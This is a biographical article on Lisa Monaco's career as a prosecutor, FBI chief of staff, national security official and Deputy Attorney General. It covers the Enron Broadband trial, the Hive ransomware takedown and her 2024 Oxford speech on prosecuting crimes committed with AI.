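# Lisa Monaco: career from national security prosecutor to Deputy Attorney General and Microsoft

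## Education, criminal prosecution and the FBI, 1990–2009

Lisa Monaco is an American lawyer who has spent most of her working life in the US Justice Department. She served as a federal prosecutor, chief of staff to FBI Director Robert Mueller, head of the department's National Security Division, President Obama's Homeland Security Advisor, and Deputy Attorney General from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 she joined Microsoft as president of global affairs.

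### The Justice Department

The Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, heads the Department of Justice, and the Deputy Attorney General ranks second and runs it from day to day. The department's *Organizational Chart* shows the FBI, the Criminal Division and the US attorneys below the deputy, who therefore oversees both the agents who investigate federal crimes and the lawyers who prosecute them. FBI agents gather evidence, but a prosecutor decides whether to take a case to court.

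Assistant attorneys general head the specialist divisions, such as Criminal, Antitrust and National Security. Despite the title, an assistant attorney general is a senior official with a large staff. According to Wikipedia's *United States Assistant Attorney General*, the head of the Criminal Division reports to the Deputy Attorney General, while the heads of Antitrust, Civil Rights and several others report to the Associate Attorney General.

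US attorneys' offices, which are organized by district, handle most federal prosecutions. The president appoints the 93 US attorneys, normally with the Senate's consent, and many of them leave when a new president takes office. The assistant US attorneys under them, who try most of the cases, usually stay. Law360's *Rank And File DOJ Attorneys Will Keep Calm And Carry On* (2024) calls these career prosecutors the department's "engine". Federal regulations are supposed to keep politics out of their hiring, as the ABA Journal explains, and civil-service rules have generally protected them from being fired for political reasons.

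That description fits the Justice Department Monaco joined better than the one she left. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strategy Relies on Acting, Interim US Attorneys* (2025) describes how the second Trump administration used temporary appointments to get around Senate confirmation in some districts. OPB's *How the Trump administration erased centuries of Justice Department experience* (2026) describes a loss of career staff that it calls unparalleled in scale. Monaco has held both career and political positions, first as an assistant US attorney and later in two posts that required a presidential nomination.

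### Training and first jobs

Monaco graduated from Harvard in 1990 with a degree in American history and literature. She spent a year as a research assistant at the magazine *The Wilson Quarterly* and another at a health-care advisory firm. In June 1992 she joined the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Joe Biden chaired. She worked on the Violence Against Women Act, which strengthened the federal response to domestic and sexual violence. It became law in September 1994, the month she left the committee.

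Monaco earned her law degree from the University of Chicago in 1997. The *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees* that she completed for the Senate in 2011 shows that she settled on government work early, with summer jobs for a local judge in Washington, in the Justice Department's congressional office and in the White House Counsel's Office. She also edited a student law journal and represented poor clients in the law school's mental health clinic. Her one listed publication, a 1996 student note written soon after she had spent two years working for a congressional committee, was about the failure of "responsive lawmaking".

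After law school, Lisa Monaco clerked for a year for Judge Jane Roth of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, helping her research cases and draft opinions. In the autumn of 1998 she became counsel to Attorney General Janet Reno, a staff job in which she advised on criminal justice, national security and the Justice Department's dealings with Congress, and never appeared in court. She became a prosecutor in January 2001, more than three years after graduating. Two short biographies, the Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco* and the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Lisa Monaco*, state that she "began her career as a federal prosecutor", which is accurate only if the clerkship and the staff job are not counted as part of her career. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, a speech she gave at Oxford in 2024, also skips the clerkship, describing her as "fresh from law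 school" when she went to work for Reno.

### Prosecuting in Washington

Monaco was an assistant US attorney for the District of Columbia from January 2001 to April 2007. She worked on the office's own cases until May 2004 and spent the rest of that time on loan, first to the Enron Task Force and then to the FBI.

Because the District of Columbia is not a state, federal prosecutors in the Washington office also handle serious local crime, and Monaco's cases ranged from street robbery to public corruption. She started in the appeals section, where she defended convictions the office had won. In 2002, the local appeals court upheld the convictions in three appeals she argued. In one, the defendant challenged the police's reliance on a confidential source to search a convenience store that served as a front for drug dealing.

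Monaco then moved to trials. By her own count, she took about 15 cases to a jury verdict, most of them alone, and tried another 30 to 40 before a judge without a jury. In February 2003 a jury acquitted a man she had charged with armed robbery on the word of a single eyewitness, the victim. Two months later another jury convicted a heroin dealer, who received 27 years in prison, 12 of them suspended. In March 2004 she and a colleague won the conviction of a city tax auditor for taking bribes to reduce local businesses' tax bills.

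None of the ten cases Monaco listed for the Senate as her most significant concerned terrorism or espionage. Before 2006, her national security work was limited to any such matters she handled for Attorney General Janet Reno.

### The Enron Broadband trial

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after inflating its profits for years. The Justice Department set up a task force the next month. It recruited prosecutors from around the country because so many in Houston had financial or personal ties to the company, according to CorpWatch's *Taking Enron to Task*. The Department of Justice reported that the task force had charged 34 people by July 2005.

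Official biographies credit Monaco with co-leading the prosecution of five former Enron executives. The five had worked for Enron Broadband Services, the company's telecommunications unit, and their trial ran in Houston from April to July 2005. The Department of Justice names the unit in a biography from her time at the National Security Division, and the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Broadband Executives Go on Trial in Alleged Fraud* (2005) quotes her telling the jury in her opening statement that the case was about "lying for profit". Monaco also worked on some pretrial motions in the separate case against Enron's founder, Kenneth Lay, and its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, but she was not on the trial team.

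The prosecution alleged two schemes. In the first, Joseph Hirko, Scott Yeager and Rex Shelby allegedly misled investors about a fiber-optic system called the Enron Intelligent Network, in press releases and at a conference for stock analysts in January 2000. Enron's share price rose from $54 to $72 within two days. The Supreme Court's *Yeager v. United States* (2009) records that Yeager then began selling stock, eventually more than $54 million worth, and that the network never fully worked.

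The other scheme involved accounting. Kevin Howard, the unit's finance chief, and Michael Krautz, an accountant, faced charges over Project Braveheart, a deal to book future earnings immediately from a video-on-demand contract with the rental chain Blockbuster. To satisfy the auditors, Enron needed an outside partner with money at risk, but prosecutors said the partner had secretly been promised repayment with a profit. The deal let the unit report $53 million in the last quarter of 2000.

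Monaco had helped prepare for the trial by negotiating guilty pleas from two of the unit's other leaders in the summer of 2004, Kevin Hannon on her own and Kenneth Rice with a colleague. Both agreed to testify, and they later received 24 and 27 months in prison, respectively. Rice told the jury that many of the claims made at the conference were false, according to the government's Supreme Court brief in *Yeager v. United States*, by Kneedler, Glavin and colleagues. Yeager also testified, saying that he had made no false statements himself and had honestly believed that engineers were fixing the network's problems.

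After 13 weeks of trial and four days of deliberation, the jury convicted no one. It acquitted three of the men on some of the 164 counts and deadlocked on the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Broadband Case Ends in Deadlock*. The judge declared a mistrial on the unresolved counts, which left the government free to retry them. That November, Monaco and her colleagues obtained three narrower indictments to replace the single broad one. She left for the FBI in January 2006, before any retrial.

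| Defendant | Jury's verdict, July 2005 | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Hirko, former co-chief executive | Not guilty on insider-trading and money-laundering counts; no verdict on the rest | Pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in 2008; 16 months in prison |
| Scott Yeager, head of strategy | Not guilty of conspiracy, securities fraud and wire fraud; no verdict on insider trading and money laundering | Acquittal on all counts by court order, 2009 |
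| Rex Shelby, head of engineering operations | Not guilty on four insider-trading counts; no verdict on 16 others | Pleaded guilty to one count of insider trading in 2010; two years' probation |
| Kevin Howard, finance chief | No verdict on any count | Convicted at a 2006 retrial; courts threw out the convictions; pleaded guilty to one count of false records in 2009; one year's probation |
| Michael Krautz, accountant | No verdict on any count | Acquitted at the 2006 retrial |

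Two of the three new indictments suffered setbacks on appeal. Yeager's case went to the Supreme Court. To convict him of insider trading, the government had to prove that he held important information the public lacked. He argued that the first jury had decided that point in his favor when it acquitted him of fraud, so the constitutional ban on double jeopardy stopped prosecutors from raising it again. The regional appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted that the acquittals alone pointed that way. But the same jury had deadlocked on insider trading, and the court reasoned that a rational jury would not have done so if it thought Yeager had no inside information. Because it could not be sure what the jurors had decided, the court allowed a retrial. In June 2009 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It held that a deadlock is a "nonevent" and that courts should look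 only at what a jury decided. Four months later, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Scott Yeager*, the Fifth Circuit ordered an acquittal on every remaining count.

Other prosecutors retried Howard and won convictions on all five counts. One of the government's theories was that he had cheated Enron of his "honest services", meaning the loyal work an employee owes an employer. Shortly after the verdict, the Fifth Circuit ruled in another Enron case that this theory fails when the company has set the goal and the employee reasonably thinks he is serving it. Prosecutors then conceded four of the five counts and unsuccessfully defended the fifth, on false records. In *United States of America v. Kevin Howard*, Judge W. Eugene Davis (2008) reasoned that the jury might have reached that verdict through the faulty conspiracy charge, and that it was impossible to know whether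 it had.

Monaco helped bring the indictment that the Supreme Court's ruling ended, but Fifth Circuit precedent supported a retrial at the time and other appeals courts disagreed with one another. The honest-services ruling came after she had left. The 2005 trial is harder to excuse. Jurors had to absorb two different frauds, five defendants and three months of technical testimony, and the decision to split the case afterward looks like an admission that it had been too big. Monaco accurately told the Senate that the jury could not reach a verdict on most of the charges, but she mentioned the acquittals only in passing, when she discussed Yeager's appeal. Three of the five men eventually pleaded guilty, each to a single count. In September 2006 the department gave her the Attorney General's Award for Exceptional Service, its highest honor, for her work on the task force.

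### Mueller's FBI and the turn to prevention

Monaco went to the FBI in January 2006 as special counsel to Mueller, still on loan from the US attorney's office. She became his deputy chief of staff and counselor in April 2007 and his chief of staff that September, and she stayed until January 2009.

Mueller had taken over the bureau a week before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he spent much of his tenure shifting it toward preventing attacks rather than solving crimes afterward. Enron was the older kind of case. The company had already collapsed, the documents existed, and investigators had to determine whether the evidence proved that particular people had committed particular crimes. A preventive investigation may start from a tip or a phone number, before there is a crime to solve. Agents have to decide how long to watch a suspect, since an early arrest may leave a weak case and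 lose the chance to find accomplices, while a late one may allow a deadly attack.

The FBI reorganized around that task. It moved agents from drug and other criminal cases to counterterrorism, hired more intelligence analysts and placed intelligence teams in its field offices, which had been poor at sharing what they knew. Congress helped by lowering the barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. In 2005 the bureau combined its counterterrorism, counterintelligence and intelligence work in a new National Security Branch.

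In the Oxford speech, Monaco said that "in the wake of 9/11" she had "helped to transform the Bureau" from one that investigated past crimes into one that worked to prevent the next attack. But she arrived more than four years after the attacks, when the new branch was already in place, and had spent the intervening years on Washington crime and Enron. Her 2011 account, that she "assisted" Mueller and other executives in "advancing" the change, is more modest and probably more accurate. She ran the director's office from day to day, advised him on national security operations, helped to oversee the new branch and dealt with the intelligence agencies and congressional staff. A chief of staff does not command agents, but she can decide which problems reach the director and keep asking whether the field offices have carried out his orders. Such follow-up may have mattered a good deal in a reorganization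 that had been under way for years, but her share of the result is impossible to measure from outside.

Civil libertarians objected that agents who did not have to wait for evidence of a crime would collect information about many people who had done nothing wrong. Agents might also suspect people because of their religion or politics, as they did when the FBI spied on civil rights and antiwar groups in the 1950s and 1960s. A trial tests the government's work in public. The Enron Broadband jurors, for example, heard Monaco's evidence and rejected part of it. Someone the FBI watches in secret but never charges gets no such hearing and may never learn of the investigation.

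Defenders of prevention reply that stopping a suicide attack is better than punishing any plotters who survive it, and that the law has long allowed police to act before harm is done, through charges such as conspiracy and attempt. They would address abuse through rules and outside inspection rather than go back to waiting for the crime.

Both sides could cite events from Monaco's time at the bureau. In March 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had repeatedly misused national security letters, which demand phone, bank and internet records without a judge's approval. The inspection caught the misuse, but years after many of the violations, and Mueller responded by creating a new compliance office. Monaco became deputy chief of staff the next month, and in August she joined an American Bar Association panel on how the FBI should balance security and civil liberties.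 In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued guidelines that let agents begin a limited inquiry, called an assessment, without any specific facts suggesting wrongdoing. The case for prevention then depended more on supervision inside the government, which the inspector general had recently shown could fail badly.

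## National security posts and private practice, 2009–2021

Monaco returned to the Justice Department in January 2009 as an associate deputy attorney general, advising the Deputy Attorney General on national security. She became the deputy's principal aide in February 2010. In July 2011 she took over the National Security Division, which did part of the internal supervision that the FBI's preventive work now depended on.

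### The National Security Division

Congress created the division in March 2006 to bring together the Criminal Division's terrorism and espionage prosecutors and the lawyers in a separate office who prepared applications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That 1978 law lets a special court, sitting in secret, approve wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, whereas an ordinary wiretap requires probable cause that someone is committing a crime. It can sometimes meet the FISA standard before it has a criminal case.

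Until 2001 the department limited contact between its prosecutors and intelligence lawyers, partly for fear that prosecutors would use intelligence wiretaps to get around the standard for criminal ones. After September 11 many officials blamed that separation for missed warnings. Congress loosened the law within weeks, but the two groups stayed in different offices until a presidential commission on intelligence failures recommended a merger. In the Justice Department's *Fact Sheet* (2006), President George W. Bush says the change will help law enforcement "connect the dots before the terrorists strike". Attorney General Eric Holder noted at Monaco's installation that she was the first woman to lead the department's national security prosecutions.

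Monaco described the merged division's work in *Assistant Attorney General Lisa Monaco Speaks at the ABA Standing Committee*, a talk to national security lawyers. Agents consulted the division throughout a terrorism or espionage investigation. Its intelligence lawyers could seek a FISA order while its prosecutors worked out whether the results could be used in open court without exposing a secret source. Together they could weigh whether to make an early arrest or continue surveillance. Monaco attended the morning threat briefing with the Attorney General and the FBI director. She said she would be "hard-pressed" to separate the division's intelligence work from its law enforcement work.

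The same intelligence lawyers also checked whether agencies were using their surveillance powers lawfully, so the division inspected activities it had helped authorize. Monaco argued that lawyers give better advice when they are part of the mission they serve. That is a good reason to trust their judgment about what will work, but a weaker reason to expect them to say no. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Justice Dept National Security Division Draws Criticism*, some intelligence officials complained that the division favored the FBI or moved too slowly for intelligence work.

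### The Arbabsiar case

In the spring of 2011 Mansour Arbabsiar, a used-car salesman from Texas with Iranian and American passports, began looking for Mexican drug traffickers to hire. He later told agents that his cousin, whom he understood to be a senior member of the Qods Force, had asked him to arrange the kidnapping of the Saudi ambassador to the United States. The Qods Force conducts covert operations abroad for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The plan soon changed from kidnapping the ambassador to killing him. The supposed cartel associate Arbabsiar met in Mexico was an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

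The Justice Department's *Manssor Arbabsiar Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court To 25 Years In Prison* gives the government's account. Arbabsiar and the informant agreed on a price of $1.5 million and discussed bombing a restaurant where the ambassador often ate. When the informant warned that US senators might die too, Arbabsiar said it was "no big deal". In August he had about $100,000 sent to an account that the FBI secretly controlled. The informant then asked him to either pay half the price or come to Mexico as a human guarantee for the rest. Arbabsiar flew there on September 28, but Mexico refused him entry, and federal agents arrested him the next day during a layover in New York. He confessed and, with agents listening, telephoned a Qods Force member in Iran, who urged him to get the killing done quickly.

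Arbabsiar pleaded guilty in October 2012 to murder-for-hire, conspiracy to commit murder-for-hire, and conspiracy to commit an act of terrorism transcending national boundaries. On May 30, 2013, Judge John Keenan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as prosecutors had asked. RFE/RL reported that his lawyers had argued for no more than 10 years, citing a mental disorder.

The plot was stopped before anyone was hurt, but the only assassin Arbabsiar hired was a government informant, and critics of such stings argue that informants can draw people into crimes they could not have carried out alone. The money and the recorded calls are good evidence that the plot had backers in Iran, though Nate Raymond reported in *Iranian-Born Man Gets 25 Years For Saudi Envoy Murder Plot* that Tehran denied this. Because Arbabsiar pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence. Monaco's share of the credit is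 limited. The informant had been meeting Arbabsiar since May, before she took office, and the US attorney's office in Manhattan ran the prosecution with help from her division. She led the division through the arrest and the plea but left before the sentencing.

### A network for state-backed hacking

Monaco had more influence over how the Justice Department dealt with foreign governments that hacked American companies and agencies. Its computer-crime prosecutors were used to thieves and vandals, but state-backed intrusions often involved classified evidence and suspects American officers could not arrest. Investigators also might not know at first whether an intrusion was theft, espionage or preparation for an attack.

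The division reviewed its cyber work and in 2012 set up the National Security Cyber Specialists network. Each US attorney's office named at least one prosecutor with a security clearance. A headquarters group drew on the division and the Criminal Division's computer-crime section. When a company or an agent reported an intrusion, the local prosecutor could get help from headquarters, which looked for leads and overlaps with cases elsewhere. The division also placed a lawyer with the FBI's cyber task force. According to the Justice Department, nearly 100 prosecutors joined the network, and its first conference, in November 2012, covered digital evidence, FISA and current threats.

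The plan borrowed from counterterrorism. In a 2012 speech in Seattle, *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Lisa Monaco Speaks*, Monaco said that prosecutions should serve "deterrence and disruption" alongside intelligence, military, diplomatic and economic measures. She also acknowledged that companies kept quiet about breaches because they feared that reporting one would turn "the corporate suite into a crime scene". The new network gave them someone to contact, but it could not remove their worries about shareholders and reputation.

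Aram Roston reported in Defense News that the department intended to prosecute foreign hackers, as it had prosecuted the mafia. Two later cases fit that plan. In May 2014, the division and the US attorney's office in Pittsburgh announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies and a labor union. In March 2016, prosecutors in New York charged seven Iranians over a campaign to knock bank websites offline. Monaco had described some of those attacks in her Seattle speech.

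The network made such cases easier to bring, and it is fair to give Monaco some credit for that. But they were not her prosecutions, since other officials built and approved the charges after she had left. The economic espionage indictment of Chinese state-controlled companies that she cited in the same speech should not be counted among these cases, because it came before the network and, by her own account, the theft did not involve hacking.

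Charging the officers in China did not put them in an American prison. An indictment can name the people responsible, restrict their travel and support later sanctions, but a government willing to protect its hackers can continue the hacking. Monaco's successor, John Carlin, kept the network and put a senior deputy in charge of it, according to Business Insurance's *Justice Department to increase focus on cyber threat, economic espionage*. As Deputy Attorney General, Monaco returned to a policy of disruption in dealing with ransomware.

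### Homeland Security Advisor

In March 2013 Monaco moved to the White House as President Obama's Homeland Security Advisor, dealing with terrorism, cyber incidents and domestic emergencies. She could summon the heads of agencies, press them for a plan and take their disagreements to the president, but she commanded none of them. The title is easy to confuse with two others. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a cabinet member who runs a department of more than 200,000 people, including border officers, airport screeners and the Coast Guard, while the National Security Advisor coordinates foreign and defense policy as a whole. Obama also considered Monaco to succeed Mueller as FBI director in 2013, before choosing James Comey.

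Monaco's job included coordinating the federal response to the Ebola epidemic of 2014. In September a traveler from Liberia fell ill in Dallas, and two nurses who treated him caught the disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued medical guidance, the Department of Homeland Security screened travelers from the affected countries at five airports, and the military built treatment centers in Liberia. In October, under heavy criticism of the response, Obama appointed Ron Klain as full-time Ebola coordinator, reporting to Monaco and National Security Advisor Susan Rice. A week later the governors of New York and New Jersey announced quarantines stricter than the White House wanted, and Monaco had no power to overrule them. The two nurses recovered, and nobody else caught Ebola in the United States. Still, Klain's appointment suggests that Monaco's office could not manage a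 large emergency on top of its other work.

After the Islamic State murdered the journalist James Foley and other American captives in 2014, relatives complained that agencies had given them little information and that officials had warned them they could be prosecuted for paying a ransom. Monaco led a review of hostage policy in response, and in June 2015 Obama set up a joint team at the FBI to coordinate recovery efforts and a special envoy at the State Department to handle diplomacy. The government kept its own ban on concessions but said it could talk to kidnappers, and the Justice Department indicated that it would not prosecute families for paying. Critics argued that tolerating private ransoms would reward kidnapping, and others thought the FBI was the wrong agency to lead in a war zone. The administration replied that families needed a single point of contact and that threatening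 them had not freed any hostages.

Monaco applied the same approach to cyber intelligence. In February 2015 she announced the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, a small office under the Director of National Intelligence. Its analysts combined other agencies' intelligence on foreign hackers, much as the National Counterterrorism Center did for terrorism, and collected none of their own. Skeptics asked why the government needed another cyber center when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security already had their own. Monaco answered that none of them had the job of giving policymakers a single combined assessment.

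In July 2016 she announced a directive that set out what each agency would do after a major cyber incident. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, would investigate the intruder. The Department of Homeland Security would help the victim repair its systems and warn others at risk. The new intelligence center would provide the overall picture. For the most serious incidents, the agencies would form a temporary coordinating group. The directive gave hacked companies a clearer idea of whom to call, but it did not decide how the United States should retaliate against a foreign government.

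### Guantanamo and the 2016 election

Obama had ordered the closure of the Guantanamo Bay prison in January 2009, and Monaco took over day-to-day work on it in 2013. Congress had barred the government from bringing detainees to the United States, even for trial. The Secretary of Defense had to approve each transfer abroad, though the White House could urge the Pentagon to move faster. The prison held 166 men when she became Homeland Security Advisor and 41 when she left.

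In February 2016 the administration sent Congress a plan to transfer the Guantánamo detainees already cleared for release and move the rest to a prison on the American mainland. Republicans objected that released detainees might return to fighting and that the others would endanger the communities around them. Human rights groups objected that the plan would continue detention without trial on the mainland. The administration replied that Guantánamo helped terrorist recruiters, cost too much and strained relations with allies, and that American prisons already held convicted terrorists safely. This was a reasonable answer on safety, but it did not address the human rights objection, because the plan kept some men in custody without charge. Congress refused to lift its ban on transfers to the mainland, and Guantánamo stayed open.

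Russian interference in the 2016 election was harder to handle. In July, WikiLeaks published emails that Russian intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. In September, Monaco, Comey and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson briefed congressional leaders, hoping both parties would jointly warn the public, and Obama privately warned Vladimir Putin to stop. The government did not publicly blame Russia until October 7. Obama announced sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials on December 29, more than seven weeks after the vote.

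Members of both parties later called that response too slow. In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the administration had been poorly prepared and had delayed partly because it feared appearing partisan. Former officials replied that an early accusation would have looked like an attempt to help Hillary Clinton, and might have damaged confidence in the vote or provoked Russia to attack voting systems. They also noted that investigators found no evidence that hackers had changed any votes.

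That defense explains the caution in September better than the wait for sanctions. WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails through October, after both the private and public warnings. Obama had the final say, but Monaco was responsible for coordinating the cyber response and shares the criticism.

### Private practice and the 2021 nomination

After leaving the White House in January 2017, Monaco became a national security analyst for CNN, taught at New York University's law school and held fellowships there and at Harvard. In 2018 she and the physician Vin Gupta published *The Next Pandemic Will Be Arriving Shortly* in the magazine Foreign Policy, urging the government to prepare. Public health specialists had given similar warnings for years, but Monaco could also draw on her experience with Ebola and on an exercise she had led for incoming Trump officials in January 2017, which included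 a flu pandemic. She was a partner at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers when COVID-19 arrived. According to O'Melveny (2021), she had joined the firm in 2019, led its coronavirus task force and co-chaired its data security and privacy practice.

Her private clients became an issue when Biden chose her as Deputy Attorney General in January 2021. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks officials' corporate ties, reviewed her financial disclosures in its *Revolver Spotlight* (2021). It listed Apple, ExxonMobil, Kia Motors and the health insurer Humana among her clients at O'Melveny. She had also advised the ride-hailing company Lyft through her own consultancy, LOM Strategies. Her clients at WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm with many former officials on its staff, included Boeing and the technology investor SoftBank. The group argued that someone who had earned millions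 from large companies might treat them leniently in office.

Federal ethics rules deal with that risk mainly through recusal, or stepping aside from a matter. Before a confirmation vote, the Office of Government Ethics reviews a nominee's finances and a signed agreement on how the nominee will avoid conflicts, according to CREW's *An overview of Biden's cabinet members' handling of financial conflicts of interest*. Biden's appointees also signed a pledge to stay out of specific matters involving former employers and clients for two years.

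These safeguards satisfied nearly all senators. Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Monday, April 19, 2021* (2021) records a 94 to 3 vote that day to end debate, and the Senate confirmed her the next day by 98 to 2. No Democrat voted against her despite the progressive groups' objection, and Steve Neavling's *Senate Confirms Lisa Monaco as President Biden's Deputy Attorney General* identifies the two opponents as Republicans Ted Cruz and Rand Paul.

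The groups then made a narrower demand, asking Biden to keep Monaco out of the choice of a new antitrust chief because the department was suing Google and investigating Apple. Their letter is described in the Washington Examiner's *Liberals aim to limit sway of Biden DOJ official*. A recusal from particular cases would not necessarily have covered that appointment. Many progressives had wanted Jonathan Kanter, a prominent critic of large technology companies, and Biden nominated him in July.

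In August 2021 Monaco's chief of staff, Anita Singh, circulated an updated list of more than two dozen organizations whose matters Monaco would avoid. The department later released it with Klapper's *Attorney General Garland Recusals* (2021), a similar memo for the Attorney General. Monaco's list included Apple, ExxonMobil and Microsoft, her future employer. She also stepped aside from any case in which O'Melveny represented a party. She could still work on general policy that affected these companies, and ethics officials could grant exceptions.

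Google was not on the list. In a May 2022 letter, the Revolving Door Project (2022) complained that Monaco had not had to recuse herself from Google matters even though WestExec had advised the company. WestExec was on her list, but that did not cover every matter involving its clients. The complaint establishes a business connection through WestExec, but not that Monaco took part in the firm's work for Google or that Google was ever her client.

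## Deputy Attorney General, 2021–2025

Monaco took office on April 21, 2021, the day after the Senate confirmed her. Under Attorney General Merrick Garland, she ran a department of more than 115,000 people, including the FBI. Unlike in her White House job, she could give orders, and a single instruction could change how every US attorney's office handled a type of case. Garland made the final decisions on the most sensitive matters, and agents and career prosecutors did the casework, so the policies of these years are easier to credit to her than the results of particular cases.

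### Disrupting ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the decryption key. Many of these criminals live in countries that will not extradite them. Monaco had faced the same problem with state-backed hackers at the National Security Division. She sought to disrupt the gangs by taking their servers, money and keys, whether or not anyone could make an arrest.

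The department's largest showcase was its operation against the Hive ransomware gang. *Justice Department Thwarts 'Hive' Ransomware Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023) reproduces the official account, which describes a business much like a franchise. Administrators wrote the software, and affiliates used it to attack victims and kept 80 percent of each ransom. An affiliate copied a victim's sensitive files, then encrypted the originals and demanded payment for both the key and a promise not to publish the copies. From June 2021, Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries and collected more than $100 million. One victim, a Midwestern hospital, had to turn away new patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and recovered its data only after paying.

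In July 2022 FBI agents from Tampa got inside the network of the ransomware gang Hive without being noticed. Over the next six months they copied decryption keys and gave them to more than 300 victims under attack and 1,000 earlier ones. Garland said in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* that, for example, a Texas school district avoided a $5 million ransom, a Louisiana hospital $3 million and a food services company $10 million. Investigators also traced two of Hive's servers to Los Angeles. In January 2023 they seized the servers under a court order and, with German and Dutch police, took over the gang's websites. "Using lawful means, we hacked the hackers," Monaco said the next day. The department announced no arrests.

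By the Justice Department's count, the operation saved victims about $130 million. That figure is the total of the ransoms Hive demanded, some of which victims would have refused to pay or bargained down, but it excludes what they would have spent on repairs. To stay hidden and keep collecting decryption keys, the agents had to leave Hive running, and the gang attacked a victim in Florida about two weeks before the seizure. Counterterrorism agents face the same choice when they decide how long to watch a suspect.

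The main objection to disruption is that gangs regroup. Tucker and Bajak (2023) reported that the FBI had "at least temporarily" dismantled Hive, but a gang called Hunters International appeared that October using much of Hive's code. Letailleur (2025) reported in *Case Study* that it had attacked at least 280 organizations by March 2025. Bitdefender reported that the gang said it had only acquired the code and was not Hive under another name. The gang announced its closure in 2025, but SecurityWeek's *Hunters International Shuts Down, Offers Free Decryptors* described it as turning into World Leaks, which steals data and threatens to publish it without encrypting anything.

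One reply is that a gang depends on its reputation with affiliates, who have reason to avoid a network that the FBI has been reading for months. Dark Reading's *'Hunters International' Cyberattackers Take Over Hive Ransomware* made that point about Hive's successor, although the successor's 280 victims suggest that it recruited well enough. The stronger reply is that the keys had already helped victims. The Louisiana hospital did not have to pay $3 million, and no later rebranding changed that. The disruption limited the damage from Hive but did not remove the people or software behind it.

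### Rewards for companies that report themselves

On October 4, 2023, Monaco announced that the Justice Department would offer leniency to companies that buy another business, discover that it has broken the law, and report it. Companies usually know about their own crimes long before prosecutors do, but a company that reports itself gives up the chance of never being caught, so the government has to offer something in return. Monaco also wanted to avoid punishing buyers for looking carefully at what they had bought.

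Under this safe harbor, as Covington (2023) summarized it, the buyer had to report the misconduct within six months of completing the purchase, cooperate with investigators, fix the problem within a year of completion, and compensate victims or give up illegal profits where appropriate. In return it received a "presumption of a declination", meaning that prosecutors would start from the position that they should not charge it. For example, a manufacturer that completed a purchase on March 1 and learned in May that its new subsidiary had been bribing foreign officials would have until September 1 to report the bribes and until the following March 1 to fix the problem. According to JD Supra, prosecutors would not treat the reported misconduct as a prior offense in any later case against the buyer.

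Compliance Podcast Network described concerns about how the department would apply the policy across different kinds of enforcement. Monaco had told each part of the department to adapt it to its own work, so a buyer might fare differently with antitrust prosecutors than with those who handle bribery. When she announced the policy, she said that clear deadlines would make it predictable and that prosecutors could adjust them when reasonable. But a company that knows when to report still does not know how much each office will demand afterward, and a presumption does not guarantee the outcome. The general approach continued after she left, and in March 2026 the department put a single corporate enforcement policy into effect for all its components, according to Global Law Experts (2026).

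### The Oxford speech on AI

In a speech at Oxford on February 14, 2024, Monaco explained how the department would treat crimes committed with AI. She argued that AI lowers the barriers to crime, letting beginners attempt hacking that was once beyond them, and makes skilled criminals more dangerous. She was particularly worried about elections, since cloned voices and fake images could mislead voters. A month earlier, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

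She then argued that existing law already covered most of this conduct. She borrowed the point from Judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 had dismissed the idea of a separate law of the internet as a "Law of the Horse". Courts decide disputes over horse sales, racing and injuries under general rules, and collecting the cases into one subject would explain nothing. "Discrimination using AI is still discrimination," Monaco said, and she said the same of price fixing and identity theft.

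Other regulators agreed. *DOJ Signals Tough Stance on Crimes Involving Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the department's Civil Rights Division and three other agencies had already issued a joint statement to that effect. Six days before the speech, the Federal Communications Commission had ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing limits on robocalls. The argument works best for crimes such as fraud, where the law forbids deceiving people for money, largely regardless of the method. It is weaker where an offense depends on what people agreed or intended. Price fixing, for example, normally requires an agreement between competitors, and their pricing software might settle on a high price without one.

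Monaco also argued that AI, like a gun, can make a crime more dangerous. Courts already give longer sentences for crimes committed with guns for that reason, and she said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences when the misuse of AI made an offense "significantly more dangerous". If the existing sentencing enhancements were inadequate, the department would ask for new ones.

This is in slight tension with the Law of the Horse. If fraud with AI is simply fraud, it is not obvious why using AI should lengthen the sentence. The two positions can be reconciled, since armed robbery is still robbery and the law also punishes the use of the gun, but that argument depends largely on whether AI is comparable to a gun.

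### The firearm comparison

A federal statute requires at least five extra years in prison for someone who uses or carries a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime, seven if the person brandishes it and ten if it is fired. Congress had passed no comparable law for AI, so prosecutors had to fit AI misuse into general enhancements in the federal sentencing guidelines, which the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency, writes for the courts.

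According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*, a judge applies the federal sentencing guidelines by giving the offense a level from 1 to 43 and placing the defendant in one of six categories based on past convictions. A table converts the two into an advisory range of months, which the judge can go above or below. For an AI-assisted fraud, the most relevant enhancement adds two levels for "sophisticated means".

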